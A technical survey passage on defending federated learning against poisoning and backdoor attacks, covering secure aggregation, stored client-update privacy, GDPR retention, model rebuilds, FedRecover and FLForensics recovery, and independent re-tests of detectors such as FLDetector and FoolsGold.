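Stored updates reveal more when clients' data is non-IID. In the tests by Bai and colleagues, the share of members identified rose from 12.6% with IID data to 76.0% in the most uneven setting. Part of the reason is that if only one client has pictures of a certain class, the label alone reveals which client a picture came from. But a detector most needs a record of the clients with the most unusual data.

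### Secure aggregation with three clients

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any individual update. In the common design, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel out in the sum.

The table uses the honest round from the three-client example, with each update already multiplied by its weight. The masks are 0.50 for A and B, −0.30 for A and C, and 0.80 for B and C.

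| Client | Weighted update | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24 | +0.50 − 0.30 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.66 | −0.50 + 0.80 | 0.96 |
| C | 0.26 | +0.30 − 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Total | 1.16 | 0 | 1.16 |

The server gets the correct global model, 1.16, but learns nothing useful from C's −0.24. Real systems use very large whole numbers that wrap around, so every masked value is equally likely. If C drops out, the total is 1.40 instead of 0.90, because two masks no longer cancel. The remaining clients must therefore be able to help the server remove those masks.

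If C instead sends its discreet malicious update of 0.95, its weighted update is 0.19, and the server receives −0.31 from C and gets a total of 1.09. The server can't tell which client lowered the total. The clients also choose new masks in each round, so even if the server knows that C took part every time, a file of C's past messages would contain only random numbers and couldn't be used to track its updates.

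This blocks Krum, the median, SURA and most other stateless detectors as well, but not BaFFLe.

Secure aggregation protects each round separately, but *Securing Secure Aggregation* (2021) points out that a server can estimate one client's update by combining the totals from many rounds with its list of who took part. Suppose A, B and C produce a total of 1.16, and in the next round A and B alone produce 0.91. If their updates have barely changed, C's was about 0.25. Even the list of participants is therefore worth deleting. The paper's remedy is to choose participants so that the server can never isolate the sum of fewer than a set number of clients' updates, which restricts how it can sample clients.

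The totals also leak information about the training data. In the 2018 tests with four clients, a participant who saw only the combined models correctly judged whether a record was in the training data 73.1% of the time, compared with 85.1% for the server, which saw each client's updates separately. The participant's accuracy was 89.0% with two clients and 67.2% with five.

### Inspection inside secure hardware

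A server can inspect updates without its operator seeing them if the inspection runs in a trusted execution environment. This is a protected area of a processor that even the machine's administrator can't read, and others can verify which program is running in it.

*CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2024) uses such hardware on both the server and the clients. Each validating client receives the other clients' models inside its protected area, runs them on its own data and looks for unusual behaviour in the hidden layers. It removes suspicious models one after another and reports its verdict. The server then clusters the verdicts so a minority of dishonest validators can't decide the outcome.

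CrowdGuard classified every model correctly in a wide range of tests, including some where clients had entirely different data. It assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious, both in each round and overall. Checking 20 models took a client 29.5 seconds on average. The method also needs more communication, since a client that checked all 100 models in the main storage example would download 4 GB per round.

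Rieger and colleagues designed CrowdGuard mainly for cross-silo training, where institutions can afford suitable machines. Everyone must also trust the hardware manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from the kind of processors these machines use.

CrowdGuard evaluates each round's models, but the protected hardware it uses could also run a stateful detector. The detector would release only the names of flagged clients and would encrypt each client's record before storing it, so a thief who copied the disk could not read the records.

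### Computing on hidden updates

Two servers can run a detector together without either seeing an update. Each client splits every number in its update into two random shares. C might split 1.30 into 7.10 for one server and −5.80 for the other. The servers can add and subtract their shares separately, but multiplying two hidden numbers requires them to exchange messages. If the operators secretly pool their shares, they can recover every update.

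Krum needs about 50 billion multiplications per round in the main storage example. The median is even harder to compute, because the servers have to compare hidden numbers for every parameter, and a comparison takes more work than a multiplication.

FLDetector would need far fewer multiplications, about 1 billion in total, because only the squared distance for each client requires them. Both servers know the global history, so they can compute the predicted change without encryption and subtract it from their shares. They need to reveal only 100 distances. Each server would store at least 4 GB of shares of the clients' last updates, and a breach of one server would not expose the updates. Tracking a client against its own past may therefore suit encryption better than comparing clients with each other. But Zhu and colleagues consider the computation and communication needed for encrypted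 aggregation an obstacle in practice.

A less demanding option is a zero-knowledge proof, with which a client can prove to the server that its hidden update is no longer than a certain length without revealing anything else. Suppose the limit on any change to the model is 0.35. The honest changes in the three-client example are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.30, so they pass, while C's extreme update of −2.00 is a change of −3.00 and fails. The most harmful update C can now send is 0.65, which gives a global model of 1.03 instead of 1.16.

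C's stealthy update is a change of only −0.05, so it passes. The proof limits the damage per round but doesn't reveal a steady bias. It also adds work for every client because it has to cover every parameter. A limit that is too tight will exclude honest clients with unusual data.

### Adding noise to the record

Noise can make stored gradients less revealing. *Enhancing poisoning attack mitigation in federated learning* (Wang, Mi and colleagues, 2025) presents LSH-FL, a method that combines perturbation with a history of gradients. AlphaGalileo's *New Defense Strategy for Federated Learning, Capping Accuracy Loss at 0.47%* reports that the model lost no more than 0.47% of its accuracy even when half of the participants were malicious. This figure doesn't measure how much someone could learn from the stored gradients.

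In the 36-round example, noise as large as the normal variation in honest updates doubles the variance, so the server needs 72 updates instead of 36 to reach the same certainty. With noise twice that size, it needs 180.

Anyone who steals the record can average away the noise, just as the detector does. Averaging 36 noisy updates cuts the noise to a sixth. To protect the whole record as well as the current noise protects a single update, the server would have to add six times as much noise to each one, and the detector would lose the benefit of averaging.

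When the client is an organisation, a moderate amount of noise might hide each person's data but leave the shift caused by poisoning visible. In a poisoned hospital's updates, that shift comes from thousands of altered examples, while each patient contributes only one or a few. A phone with a single owner holds only that person's data, so noise that hides the data also hides the client's behaviour.

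Noise that clients add during training protects the updates before the server sees them, but it reduces the model's accuracy. In the genomic tests, neither attack identified anyone at a low false positive rate when the privacy parameter ε was 10 (smaller values mean more noise). When ε was 200, one attack still found four of the 13 members. Bai and colleagues tried fairly weak noise on all clients, and the model's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 46% to about 30%. One attack became little better than guessing, but another still had an AUC of 0.98.

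In their own method, clients train on different classes in different rounds and add noise that cancels out in the average. This reduced the two AUCs to 0.54 and 0.69, with a loss of four percentage points. It would probably also cause errors in a detector that predicts each client's next update, because honest clients would keep changing what they train on.

### Keeping only scores or projections

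If a server stores only trust scores or reported losses, as FL-LTD does, someone who steals its records can reconstruct very little from them. The server can still read every update when it arrives, however, and a stored sequence of losses can show when a client's data changed.

Random projections can leak private information despite their small size. A projection of 10,000 numbers is designed to preserve the angle between two vectors, and the attack by Zhu and colleagues relies on that angle. Someone who steals both the stored projections and the secret seed can project a candidate record's gradient and compare it with a stored projection. The comparison has an error of about 0.01, which would hide the weakest signals but not strong ones. The server should therefore protect stored projections as it would protect updates.

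### What European law requires

Article 4 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The regulation doesn't mention model updates. Under Recital 26, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the methods that anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost and the technology available.

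By this test, an update from a phone is probably personal data if the server stores it under a stable identifier, since it reflects what one person typed. A hospital's update is a less clear case because it combines data from many patients. But if someone could use it to confirm that a particular patient was in the training data, the hospital would find it hard to call the update anonymous.

The European Data Protection Board took a similar approach to finished models in Opinion 28/2024. The Board considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it is insignificant. An update usually reveals more about one client than the global model does, so this test would be harder for an update to pass.

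Replacing a client's name with a code doesn't make the record anonymous for an operator who can reverse the code. But in *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that such data may not be personal for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. Separating the codes from the updates is therefore useful both legally and technically.

The GDPR's storage limitation principle, in Article 5, allows an operator to keep identifiable data "for no longer than is necessary" for its purpose. The regulation sets no number of days, but under Recital 39 the operator should set time limits for deletion or review. Recital 49 recognises network security as a legitimate interest where the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. That could justify keeping ten rounds of updates for a detector that uses ten, but would be unlikely to justify keeping them indefinitely in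 case they prove useful.

Under Article 17, people can ask for their data to be erased, for example when they withdraw consent or the data is no longer needed. There are exceptions, including for legal claims. The operator must act without undue delay and normally has to reply within a month.

In cross-silo training among hospitals, the right to deletion belongs to the patient, not the hospital. The server can't remove one patient's contribution from a stored update, because several training steps have mixed the patient's data with everyone else's. It would have to delete every update that included the patient. If the server stores updates only for a short time, the affected ones may be gone before anyone processes the request, provided the hospital stops training on the patient's data.

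### A retention procedure

An operator can use these steps before training starts:

1. Check that clients return often enough for a record to help. If they don't, use secure aggregation and keep no client records.
2. Write down which detector will use each stored item. If none will, don't store it.
3. Give each client a random code, and keep the list of names on a separate system.
4. Set a deletion date for each item, using the table below, and apply it to backups too.
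5. Encrypt everything linked to a client, and log each time a person reads it.
6. Rehearse an erasure request, including finding every copy.

The periods in the table are starting points, not legal limits.

| Item | Delete | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Updates from the current round | When the round ends | The detector only |
| Latest update from each client | When the next arrives, or after 50 rounds' absence | The detector only |
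| Scores and flags | 90 days after training ends | Security staff |
| Archive for tracing attackers | 30 days after the model goes into use | Two named people, acting together |
| Past global models | When the detector no longer uses them | Engineers |
| List of names and codes | With the last record that uses a code | Registration staff |

The archive of client updates is the hardest item to justify keeping. However, someone may discover a backdoor months after the model goes into use, and the server can't trace it if it has already deleted the archive. An operator who needs to keep updates for longer could keep only those from a few late rounds, although these also reveal the most about membership in the training data. Deleting a client's records doesn't remove its influence from the global model. That takes retraining or a special repair method.

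## Restarting training and rebuilding the global model

To rebuild the global model, a server trains a new one from scratch, so much of a stateful detector's record stops being useful. The server still has its list of flagged clients, but it can't reliably predict a client's next update from one computed for a different model. Frequent rebuilds therefore weaken the case for tracking clients. However, stored updates can greatly reduce the work of rebuilding after an attack. In one test, they saved clients 88% of the work of retraining.

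### What carries over to the new model

In the one-parameter example of FLDetector, the typical honest client last sent −0.17, when the global model was at 1.10. Suppose the server restarts the model at 0.00. The server estimates a slope of 2.5, so it predicts that the client will send −0.17 − 2.5 × 1.10 = −2.92. The client's true slope is 2.3, so it sends −2.70. This is 0.22 from the prediction, compared with 0.02 before the restart, although the client's behaviour hasn't changed.

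In a neural network the mismatch is usually worse. A network that starts from different random weights may learn the same patterns in different neurons, so a given parameter no longer has the same role. FoolsGold's totals and the models FLANDERS uses for its forecasts lose their meaning for the same reason. They keep some value if the server reuses the old starting weights, because the old and new models then follow the same path at first.

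Even one stored number per client can cause false alarms after a restart. FL-LTD flags a client whose reported loss changes sharply. If a ten-class model ended its old training with a loss of 0.20 and the new one starts with random guesses, the loss rises to about 2.30, an increase of 1,050%. The server would flag every client unless it cleared the old losses first.

Trust scores can carry over to the new training run because they describe the client rather than the model. But the server then also carries over its old mistakes, and an attacker can use trust gained in the old run.

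| Record | What to do at a rebuild |
|---|---|
| Client identities, credentials and flags | Keep |
| Trust scores | Keep, perhaps at a reduced value |
| Last reported loss | Clear |
| Last update, running total or forecast | Clear, unless the new model has the same starting weights |
| BaFFLe's past models, GShield's normal range | Collect again |
| SURA's clean images | Keep, but check the threshold again if the network changes |

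### Detectors that need retraining

Some detectors are trained models, and rebuilding the global model can make them outdated even if they judge each round separately. In 2020, Li and colleagues followed their earlier autoencoder with a detector that uses a variational autoencoder, a network that learns the statistical pattern of its inputs. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the server trains a model on its own clean data and collects the resulting updates. It then trains the autoencoder to reconstruct those updates, and flags clients whose updates the autoencoder reconstructs badly.

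If the new global model has a different architecture, its updates have a different length and the autoencoder can't process them. If the architecture stays the same but the starting weights or learning rate change, the autoencoder can process the updates, but honest ones may be unlike those it was trained on. The server would then have to repeat the simulated training before every rebuild.

The method was unreliable even without a rebuild. Zhang and colleagues gave it a large advantage by using all the clients' training data as its clean data. It made no mistakes against the A Little Is Enough attack on MNIST with three robust aggregation rules, but it flagged every honest client in a test on CIFAR-10 with plain averaging.

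Raza, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, look at how a model responds to data instead of at its parameters. The server trains a reference model on public data and records the activations in its last convolutional layer. An auditor model learns what normal activations look like. In each round, the server loads a client's weights into the reference model, runs public test data through it, and counts the percentage of examples that the auditor finds abnormal. It rejects the client if the percentage exceeds:

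$$P = h_{\text{test}} + \alpha\,|h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{train}}|$$

Here h_test and h_train are the reference model's percentages on test and training data, and α is a tolerance that Raza and colleagues set to 1. When they classified human activities from sensor data, the threshold was 30%. Honest clients scored 10–24% and the attacker scored at least 81%.

Raza and colleagues argue that networks with the same architecture, trained on similar data from different random starts, have similar activations. If so, the auditor would still work after a rebuild that kept the same architecture and task. But the same pattern may appear in a different channel of the new network, and an auditor that reads the channels in a fixed order could wrongly flag this change as an attack.

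Honest clients' models may also look abnormal early in a rebuild, because the auditor learned from a fully trained model. The tests couldn't show this problem because the global model reached its best accuracy after one round. They also used only three clients, one of them malicious. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails if the data changes drastically or new classes keep appearing, both common reasons to rebuild a model.

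In *FIDELIS* (Carney, Dagher and colleagues, 2025), the clients build the detector, called a judge model. Each client repeatedly trains the initial global model on a public dataset and reduces the gradients from each run to 45 statistics, such as their average size and spread. The client then trains an isolation forest, an algorithm that looks for unusual combinations of values, on these statistics. The clients vote on which judge to use and keep it throughout federated training.

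The 45 statistics don't depend on the order or number of parameters, so a change of starting weights may affect a judge less than an autoencoder that takes whole updates as input. However, the judge was trained on runs that began with one particular model. If the new model starts from different weights, the safe choice is to build new judges and vote again. The time required is proportional to the number of clients, and most of it is spent training the image network, not the forest.

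### Warm-up periods

Most detectors that use history need some rounds of the new training before they work properly. The table gives this warm-up period in rounds, which is also the percentage of a 100-round rebuild that it takes up.

| Detector | Rounds before full detection |
|---|---|
| SURA | 0 |
| FLANDERS | 1 |
| FedMAST, without stored history | 2 for most tests, about 50 for its running averages |
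| GShield | 5 in the main example |
| BaFFLe | About 20 |
| SafeFL | 25 or 30 |
| FLDetector | 50 by default |

Only some methods protect the server during these rounds. SafeFL filters the clients' models from the start, but GShield has no protection until its warm-up ends.

FLDetector's 50-round wait before detection is cautious. Zhang and colleagues started detection as early as round 10 in a test with the scaling attack on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell slightly because the scores were less stable, but the detector still removed most attackers and the backdoor failed.

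FedMAST's main tests began with statistics from 50 attack-free rounds. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* also reports a test without these statistics, in which a client attacked from the first round. The server accepted the malicious updates in rounds 1 and 2, and the backdoor's success rate reached about 20%. From round 3 on, it rejected all 98 remaining malicious updates.

That attack scaled up its updates, which makes them relatively easy to spot. For subtler attacks, FedMAST needs its running average for each client, and it doesn't act on that average until the client has appeared five times. These tests used ten of 100 clients per round, so five appearances take about 50 rounds.

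An operator could save the 50-round history and reload it at each rebuild. This should work if the architecture, the data and the training settings stay the same. If any of these changes, honest updates may no longer match the stored statistics, and leaving two rounds unprotected may do less harm than using a misleading baseline.

### The cost of FLDetector's restart rule

FLDetector causes rebuilds as well as suffering from them. As soon as it flags any client, the server stops training, removes the flagged clients and starts again for the full number of rounds. If detection happens in rounds d₁ to d_r of a training run planned for T rounds, the extra training as a share of the original plan is:

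$$\frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_r}{T}$$

In the test where attackers alternated between poisoning and behaving honestly, FLDetector could detect them around round 60. The table uses this figure for different plans and includes a case of late detection.

| Planned rounds | Round of detection | Restarts | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 60 | 1 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 60 | 1 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 60 | 3 | 18% |
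| 1,000 | 900 | 1 | 90% |
| 100 | 60 | 1 | 60% |

When a training run is long and detection comes early, restarting adds relatively few rounds. But if the server rebuilds the model every 100 rounds, the same 60-round detection delay leaves 60% of each run unprotected. The server must then either restart, which adds 60 rounds, or release a model that attackers helped to train. Keeping the list of flagged clients stops known attackers from joining the next rebuild, but any new attacker can still go undetected for 60 rounds.

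An attacker can also exploit the rule by having its clients misbehave one at a time, each just long enough to trigger a restart. With 28 clients and 60 rounds per restart, this would add 1,680 rounds to a 1,000-round plan. A single client that waited until round 900 to misbehave would waste nearly a whole training run. An operator could limit this by capping automatic restarts and, once the cap is reached, excluding flagged clients without restarting.

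Returning to an earlier copy of the model would take less work than starting from scratch, but the server usually doesn't know when the attack began.

### Honest clients lost at each restart

Each restart can also remove honest clients. In the CIFAR-10 test with the A Little Is Enough attack and median aggregation, FLDetector flagged 15% of the honest clients. If each of three restarts removed 15% of the honest clients still taking part, their number would fall from 72 to 61, then 52, then 44.

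In a re-test of FLDetector by Jia and colleagues, restarting training would have made matters worse. They ran it on CIFAR-10 with 80 honest clients and 20 attackers, who planted a backdoor without scaling up their updates. FLDetector flagged 43 honest clients and only three attackers, so restarting without the flagged clients would have raised the attackers' share from 20% to 31%. With the A Little Is Enough attack, it flagged all 80 honest clients and none of the attackers, so the restarted model would have learned only from attackers.

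Zhang and colleagues reported no errors against the A Little Is Enough attack on MNIST, but Jia and colleagues found that the detector misclassified every client. Differences in the training set-up may explain the gap. Since the detector still separated the two groups, the attackers' updates must have been more predictable than the honest clients' updates.

A simple safeguard is to require a person's approval before a restart that would remove more than, say, a quarter of the clients. A scheduled rebuild is a good time to readmit flagged clients at a low weight, because the server can test them again on a new model.

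### FedRecover: replaying the old training

Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, use stored updates to avoid most of the work of retraining. During the original training, the server saves every global model and every client's update. Once a detector has identified the attackers, the server removes them, returns to the original starting weights and replays the training without them. In most rounds it estimates what each remaining client would have sent instead of asking the client:

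$$\hat g_i^t = \bar g_i^t + \tilde H_i^t\,(\hat w_t - \bar w_t)$$

Here ḡ_i^t is the update that client i sent in round t of the original training, when the global model was w̄_t. The recovered model in the same round is ŵ_t, and H̃_i^t is an approximate Hessian. FLDetector corrects a client's update from the previous round, whereas FedRecover corrects the client's update from the same round of the original training.

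Suppose a client sent a gradient of −0.40 when the poisoned model was at 1.00. Without the attackers, the model would have reached 1.20 by that round. If the slope of the gradient is 2.5, the client's estimated gradient at 1.20 is −0.40 + 2.5 × 0.20 = 0.10. The sign has changed, so reusing the old gradient would push the recovered model the wrong way. When Cao and colleagues replayed the stored updates without corrections, the result was little better than random guessing.

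They also tried a single Hessian for all clients, as in FLDetector, and found that it could fail just as badly. FedRecover therefore estimates one for each client, which requires some true updates for comparison. The server asks clients to train in four situations:

1. It asks all of them in the first 20 rounds.
2. After that, it asks all of them in every tenth round, so that errors don't build up.
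3. It asks an individual client whenever an estimated update contains an unusually large value.
4. It asks all of them in the last five rounds.

Without the third step, the number of rounds in which each client trains is:

$$T_w + T_f + \left\lfloor \frac{T - T_w - T_f}{T_c} \right\rfloor$$

Here T_w = 20, T_f = 5 and T_c = 10, and the brackets mean rounding down. The table shows how the saving depends on the number of rounds the server has to replay.

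| Rounds to replay | Rounds in which clients train | Rounds saved | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 28 | 32 | 53% |
| 100 | 32 | 68 | 68% |
| 900 | 112 | 788 | 88% |
| 2,000 | 222 | 1,778 | 89% |

An archive saves only 32 rounds if the detector catches attackers at round 60 of 1,000, but 788 if it catches them at round 900. A full archive is therefore most useful to an operator whose detector is slow or who finds attacks only after training.

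### How well FedRecover worked

Cao and colleagues tested FedRecover on four datasets with three aggregation rules, against an untargeted attack and a backdoor attack. In an MNIST test with 100 clients, 40 of them malicious, the backdoor succeeded on every triggered image under the trimmed mean. FedRecover reduced this to 1%, with an error rate of 7% on clean images. Full retraining gave the same results, but FedRecover required an average of 88% less computing and communication from clients.

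Cao and colleagues also prove a limit on the difference between the recovered and the retrained model. If each estimated update is wrong by at most ε and the learning rate η is small, the difference in the long run is at most:

$$\frac{\eta\varepsilon}{1-\sqrt{1-\eta\mu}} \approx \frac{2\varepsilon}{\mu}$$

As before, μ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards. The errors therefore stay bounded. But the proof requires plain averaging, a detector that finds every attacker, and a loss with a simple bowl shape, which neural networks don't have.

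In the experiments, FedRecover worked about as well as retraining when detection was imperfect, except with plain averaging when the detector missed 40% or more of the attackers. Against the untargeted attack, FedRecover saved less work as clients' data grew more varied, because more estimates contained large values and the server had to ask more clients to train.

The 88% figure compares FedRecover with retraining in which each client processes one small batch per round. In federated averaging, clients normally process many more. When clients processed 50 batches per round, retraining needed 35% less communication than FedRecover but over 30 times as much computing. An operator whose main problem is slow connections may therefore save nothing by keeping the archive.

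The server can also avoid the archive by fine-tuning the poisoned model on clean data. On MNIST, fine-tuning on about 1,000 clean examples worked about as well as FedRecover. Fine-tuning did much worse with fewer examples, or with examples whose mix of classes differed from the clients' data.

### What FedRecover needs from the server and clients

The archive used up to 200 GB in the tests. Cao and colleagues estimate that the archive would need about 100 TB for a million clients that each take part in 100 rounds, even with a small image network. In the main storage example, the 1,000 global models add only 40 GB to the 4 TB of updates.

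Cao and colleagues say that the computation needed for each estimate grows with the square of the number of parameters. For 80 remaining clients and 1,000 rounds of the example model, that would mean about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, or almost two days on a processor that performs 10¹⁴ per second. The computation in their published algorithm grows only in proportion to the number of parameters, so it needs far fewer operations. Reading the 3.2 TB of relevant updates from disk at 1 GB per second would take about 53 minutes, probably longer than the algorithm's calculations.

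The remaining clients must also still be available and have roughly the same data. That is realistic for hospitals, but most phones wouldn't return in the right rounds. FedRecover also doesn't suit a scheduled rebuild meant to include new data, because the stored updates reflect the old data and the server would recover an old model.

### FLForensics: tracing attackers after deployment

FedRecover needs a list of attackers, and sometimes nobody suspects an attack until the model is in use. FLForensics, the tracing method of Jia and colleagues, can then find the attackers by giving each client two scores. If the finished model gives input x the wrong label y, the first score is:

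$$s_i = -\sum_{t \in \Omega} \alpha_t\, \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t)^{\top} u_i^t$$

Here Ω is the set of saved rounds in which the client took part, α_t is the learning rate and u_i^t is the client's update. The gradient of the loss ℓ shows which changes would make the wrong answer less likely, so a client that moved the model the opposite way gets a positive score. The second score, s′_i, uses a random input with the same label.

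The server then groups clients with similar pairs of scores and treats every group with a positive average s_i as suspect. For each suspect group, it divides the total of s′_i by the total of s_i. Groups of attackers should have a low ratio because attackers score high mainly on s_i. It flags a group if its ratio is no higher than the ratio for all suspect groups combined.

This rule always flags someone if there is a suspect group, because at least one group must be at or below the combined ratio. If the model made an ordinary mistake, the server would flag honest clients. Jia and colleagues suggest first checking whether the two scores are similar in every suspect group, which indicates an ordinary mistake.

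Tracing doesn't need a complete archive. On CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, FLForensics made no errors with 50 or 150 saved rounds. With ten, it found every attacker but wrongly flagged about 4% of honest clients. Saving 150 rounds took 15.22 GB, so 50 would take about 5 GB.

Another of their storage figures looks too low. They report 22.20 GB for 100 saved rounds from 40 clients training ResNet-50. That network has over 23 million parameters, so full updates at 4 bytes per parameter would take more than 360 GB.

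Attackers who poisoned only some rounds were harder to trace but did less harm. When each attacker had a 20% chance of poisoning a given round, FLForensics missed 35% of the attackers, and the backdoor succeeded on 20% of triggered images. An attacker who knows that the server saves every tenth round could behave honestly in just those rounds. The server can prevent this by choosing the rounds at random and keeping the choice secret.

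The global model still has to be repaired after the attackers are found. In one CIFAR-10 test, FLForensics found 18 of 20 attackers, and Jia and colleagues retrained the model without those 18. The attack's success rate fell from 17.4% to 5.6%, while accuracy rose slightly. The researchers suggest FedRecover as a more efficient alternative to retraining, but it would need updates from every round, not only those saved for tracing.

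### Recovery with less storage

Removing a client's influence from a model is a form of machine unlearning. The simplest method subtracts the client's past updates from the global model, but the server must store every client's updates because it doesn't know in advance which clients it will need to remove. *Memory-Efficient Distributed Unlearning* (2025) calculates that even 16 clients training a compact image network for 300 rounds would produce about 127 GB of updates.

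An archive of client updates can leave out most rounds. *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024), which studies models that rank search results, describes a method that stores updates only at regular intervals. The remaining clients then retrain briefly using the stored updates. Storing updates every ten rounds cuts storage and communication to a tenth of what full retraining needs. If clients also do half as much local training per round, their total computing falls to a twentieth.

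*FedTrident* (2026) stores only the sum of each client's updates, which takes 4 GB instead of 4 TB in the main example. When the server identifies an attacker, it subtracts the attacker's averaged contribution from the global model. FoolsGold already keeps such a sum for each client, so one record could serve both detection and repair.

Subtracting an attacker's updates doesn't account for how honest clients react to the attack. Suppose that in each round honest clients close half the gap between the model and its best value, while an attacker pushes the model down by 0.10. After ten rounds the model is only about 0.20 too low, because honest clients have corrected most of the damage. The attacker's updates total −1.00, so subtracting them leaves the model about 0.80 too high. Subtraction therefore works best soon after an attack begins, and the model probably needs some more honest training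 afterwards.

*Not All Retained Clients Are Equal* (2026) stores even less per client, only two numbers and one vector the size of the model's final classification layer. If that layer has 5,130 parameters, the records of 100 clients take about 2 MB. They help the server choose which remaining clients should take part in unlearning, but they don't contain enough information to replay the training.

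Some methods store no history. The method in *Federated Unlearning Made Practical* (2025) reverses an update from the client whose data the model should forget. This approach suits a hospital that withdraws from a project, but an attacker has no reason to supply an honest update for the server to reverse.

The survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) notes that methods with modest server storage often restrict the original training instead, for example by rounding updates or simplifying the network. An operator has to adopt these restrictions before an attack. Further training can also undo recovery by bringing back what the model forgot. To prevent this, *FedCARE* (2026) freezes part of the network on clients and filters their updates.

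*PDLRecover* (2025) addresses privacy more than storage. Clients jointly compute the recovered model without revealing their individual updates, but the method still depends on historical data. The paper leaves reducing that dependence to future work.

### When storing history costs less than retraining

An operator pays for an archive in every training run but benefits only when an attack makes it necessary. Let R be the cost of full retraining, r the share of that cost that the archive would save, and S the cost of storing and protecting it. If q is the probability that the server will actually use the archive, storing it is worthwhile when:

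$$q > \frac{S}{rR}$$

Suppose retraining for 1,000 rounds costs $5,000 in computing, communication and staff time. Storing the archive costs $300, and access controls and audits add $200 regardless of the archive's size. The table compares this case with a smaller archive and a shorter training run. All prices are assumptions.

| Training and archive | S | R | r | Worth storing if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
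| 1,000 rounds, every update | $500 | $5,000 | 88% | 11% |
| 1,000 rounds, every tenth round | $230 | $5,000 | 90% | 5% |
| 100 rounds, every update | $230 | $500 | 68% | 68% |

The second row is based on the assumption that the results for search rankings also apply to the operator's model. In the third row, retraining takes so few resources that the archive is worth keeping only if most runs need it.

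The probability q is lower than the probability of an attack because the operator must also discover the attack before deleting the archive, identify most of the attackers, and still have enough honest clients available with similar data. If a poisoned model does serious harm while it is in use, the operator should add the value of a faster recovery to rR. If the server rebuilds the model every 100 rounds on new data, the next rebuild will replace a poisoned model anyway, so it is usually worth keeping a list of flagged clients but not an archive of their updates.

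## Testing a detector before relying on it

Stateful detectors have done much worse in other researchers' tests than in their designers' own. FLDetector caught nearly every attacker in most of its original tests, but it missed 17 of 20 attackers in one retest and all of them in several others. A change in the attack, the data or the clients' training can reverse the result, so an operator should test a detector under the conditions in which it will run.

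### FLDetector on five datasets

Jia and colleagues re-tested FLDetector on non-IID data with 20% of clients malicious and every client taking part in every round. They used the unscaled backdoor, A Little Is Enough, and the edge attack, in which malicious clients add unusual, mislabelled examples to their data and then train normally. Each cell of the table gives the share of attackers missed, followed by the share of honest clients flagged.

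| Dataset | Unscaled backdoor | A Little Is Enough | Edge attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5% / 4% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 80% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% / 14% | 100% / 100% | 80% / 56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85% / 54% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 80% |
| Photographs of fruit | 88% / 44% | 100% / 91% | 25% / 28% |
| Tweets | 100% / 98% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 90% |

If a detector flagged clients at random, the two figures would add up to about 100%. They add up to more than that in 12 of the 15 cases, so FLDetector was usually worse than chance.

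Three stateless defences worked against the A Little Is Enough attack on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. They were the median, the clustering defence FLAME, and FLTrust, which weights clients by their agreement with an update the server computes from clean data. Each kept the backdoor's success rate below 2% on MNIST, but the rate was at least 95% with each of them on CIFAR-10.

Neil Gong helped design FLDetector and also worked on this re-test, so the re-test isn't fully independent. The researchers were also presenting FLForensics, which is more useful if detection during training fails.

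### Opposite results on CIFAR-10

Dou and colleagues tested FLDetector against a scaling attack on CIFAR-10 and found that it classified every client correctly. When Jia and colleagues re-tested it, it classified 40% of clients correctly. Both groups used 100 clients, 1,500 rounds, the same type of network and the same method of dividing the data.

The two studies differ in the amount of local training. Dou and colleagues describe clients that take one training step per round, which is close to what FLDetector's equation assumes. Clients in the other study made a full pass over their data, which took about eight steps. Jia and colleagues also left the malicious updates unscaled, which probably made them harder to detect.

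The next table shows the share of clients that each of three detectors classified correctly in the CIFAR-10 tests by Dou and colleagues. In every row except the first, 30 of the 100 clients were attackers.

| Attack | FLDetector | FLAME | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 57% | 82% |
| Untargeted | 96% | 78% | 85% |
| Scaling | 100% | 84% | 75% |
| Distributed backdoor | 89% | 82% | 80% |
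| Untargeted and distributed backdoor together | 87% | 81% | 88% |
| Scaling and distributed backdoor together | 69% | 89% | 76% |

FLDetector was the best of the three when all attackers used the same method. When some used the untargeted attack and others the distributed backdoor, it almost matched FLTrust. But when scaling was combined with the distributed backdoor, it did slightly worse than a detector that accepted everyone, which would have classified 70% of clients correctly.

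The first row covers the case with no attackers, which the original tests left out. In that case, FLDetector rejected 35% of honest clients on CIFAR-10 and between 32% and 48% across five datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, the model reached 41% accuracy without an attack, compared with 50% under the scaling attack. The clustering step is a likely reason.

These figures need some caution because Dou and colleagues were promoting their own detector and their error rates contain inconsistencies. Their server also ignored flagged clients for one round, whereas FLDetector's rule would have expelled them and restarted training.

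### FoolsGold in a benchmark of 17 defences

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested 17 defences against 15 attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using IID and non-IID data and two training procedures, for a total of 2,040 combinations. Of the defences tested, only FoolsGold keeps a running total of each client's updates. The table shows the model's average accuracy on non-IID MNIST under attacks that manipulate updates.

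| Defence | One local step per round | Several local steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 47.0% | 56.5% |
| Median | 52.3% | 59.7% |
| FLAME | 55.0% | 70.9% |
| FoolsGold | 81.1% | 41.5% |
| FLTrust | 88.3% | 90.8% |

With one local step, FoolsGold was second only to FLTrust among all 17 defences. With several, it did worse than plain averaging.

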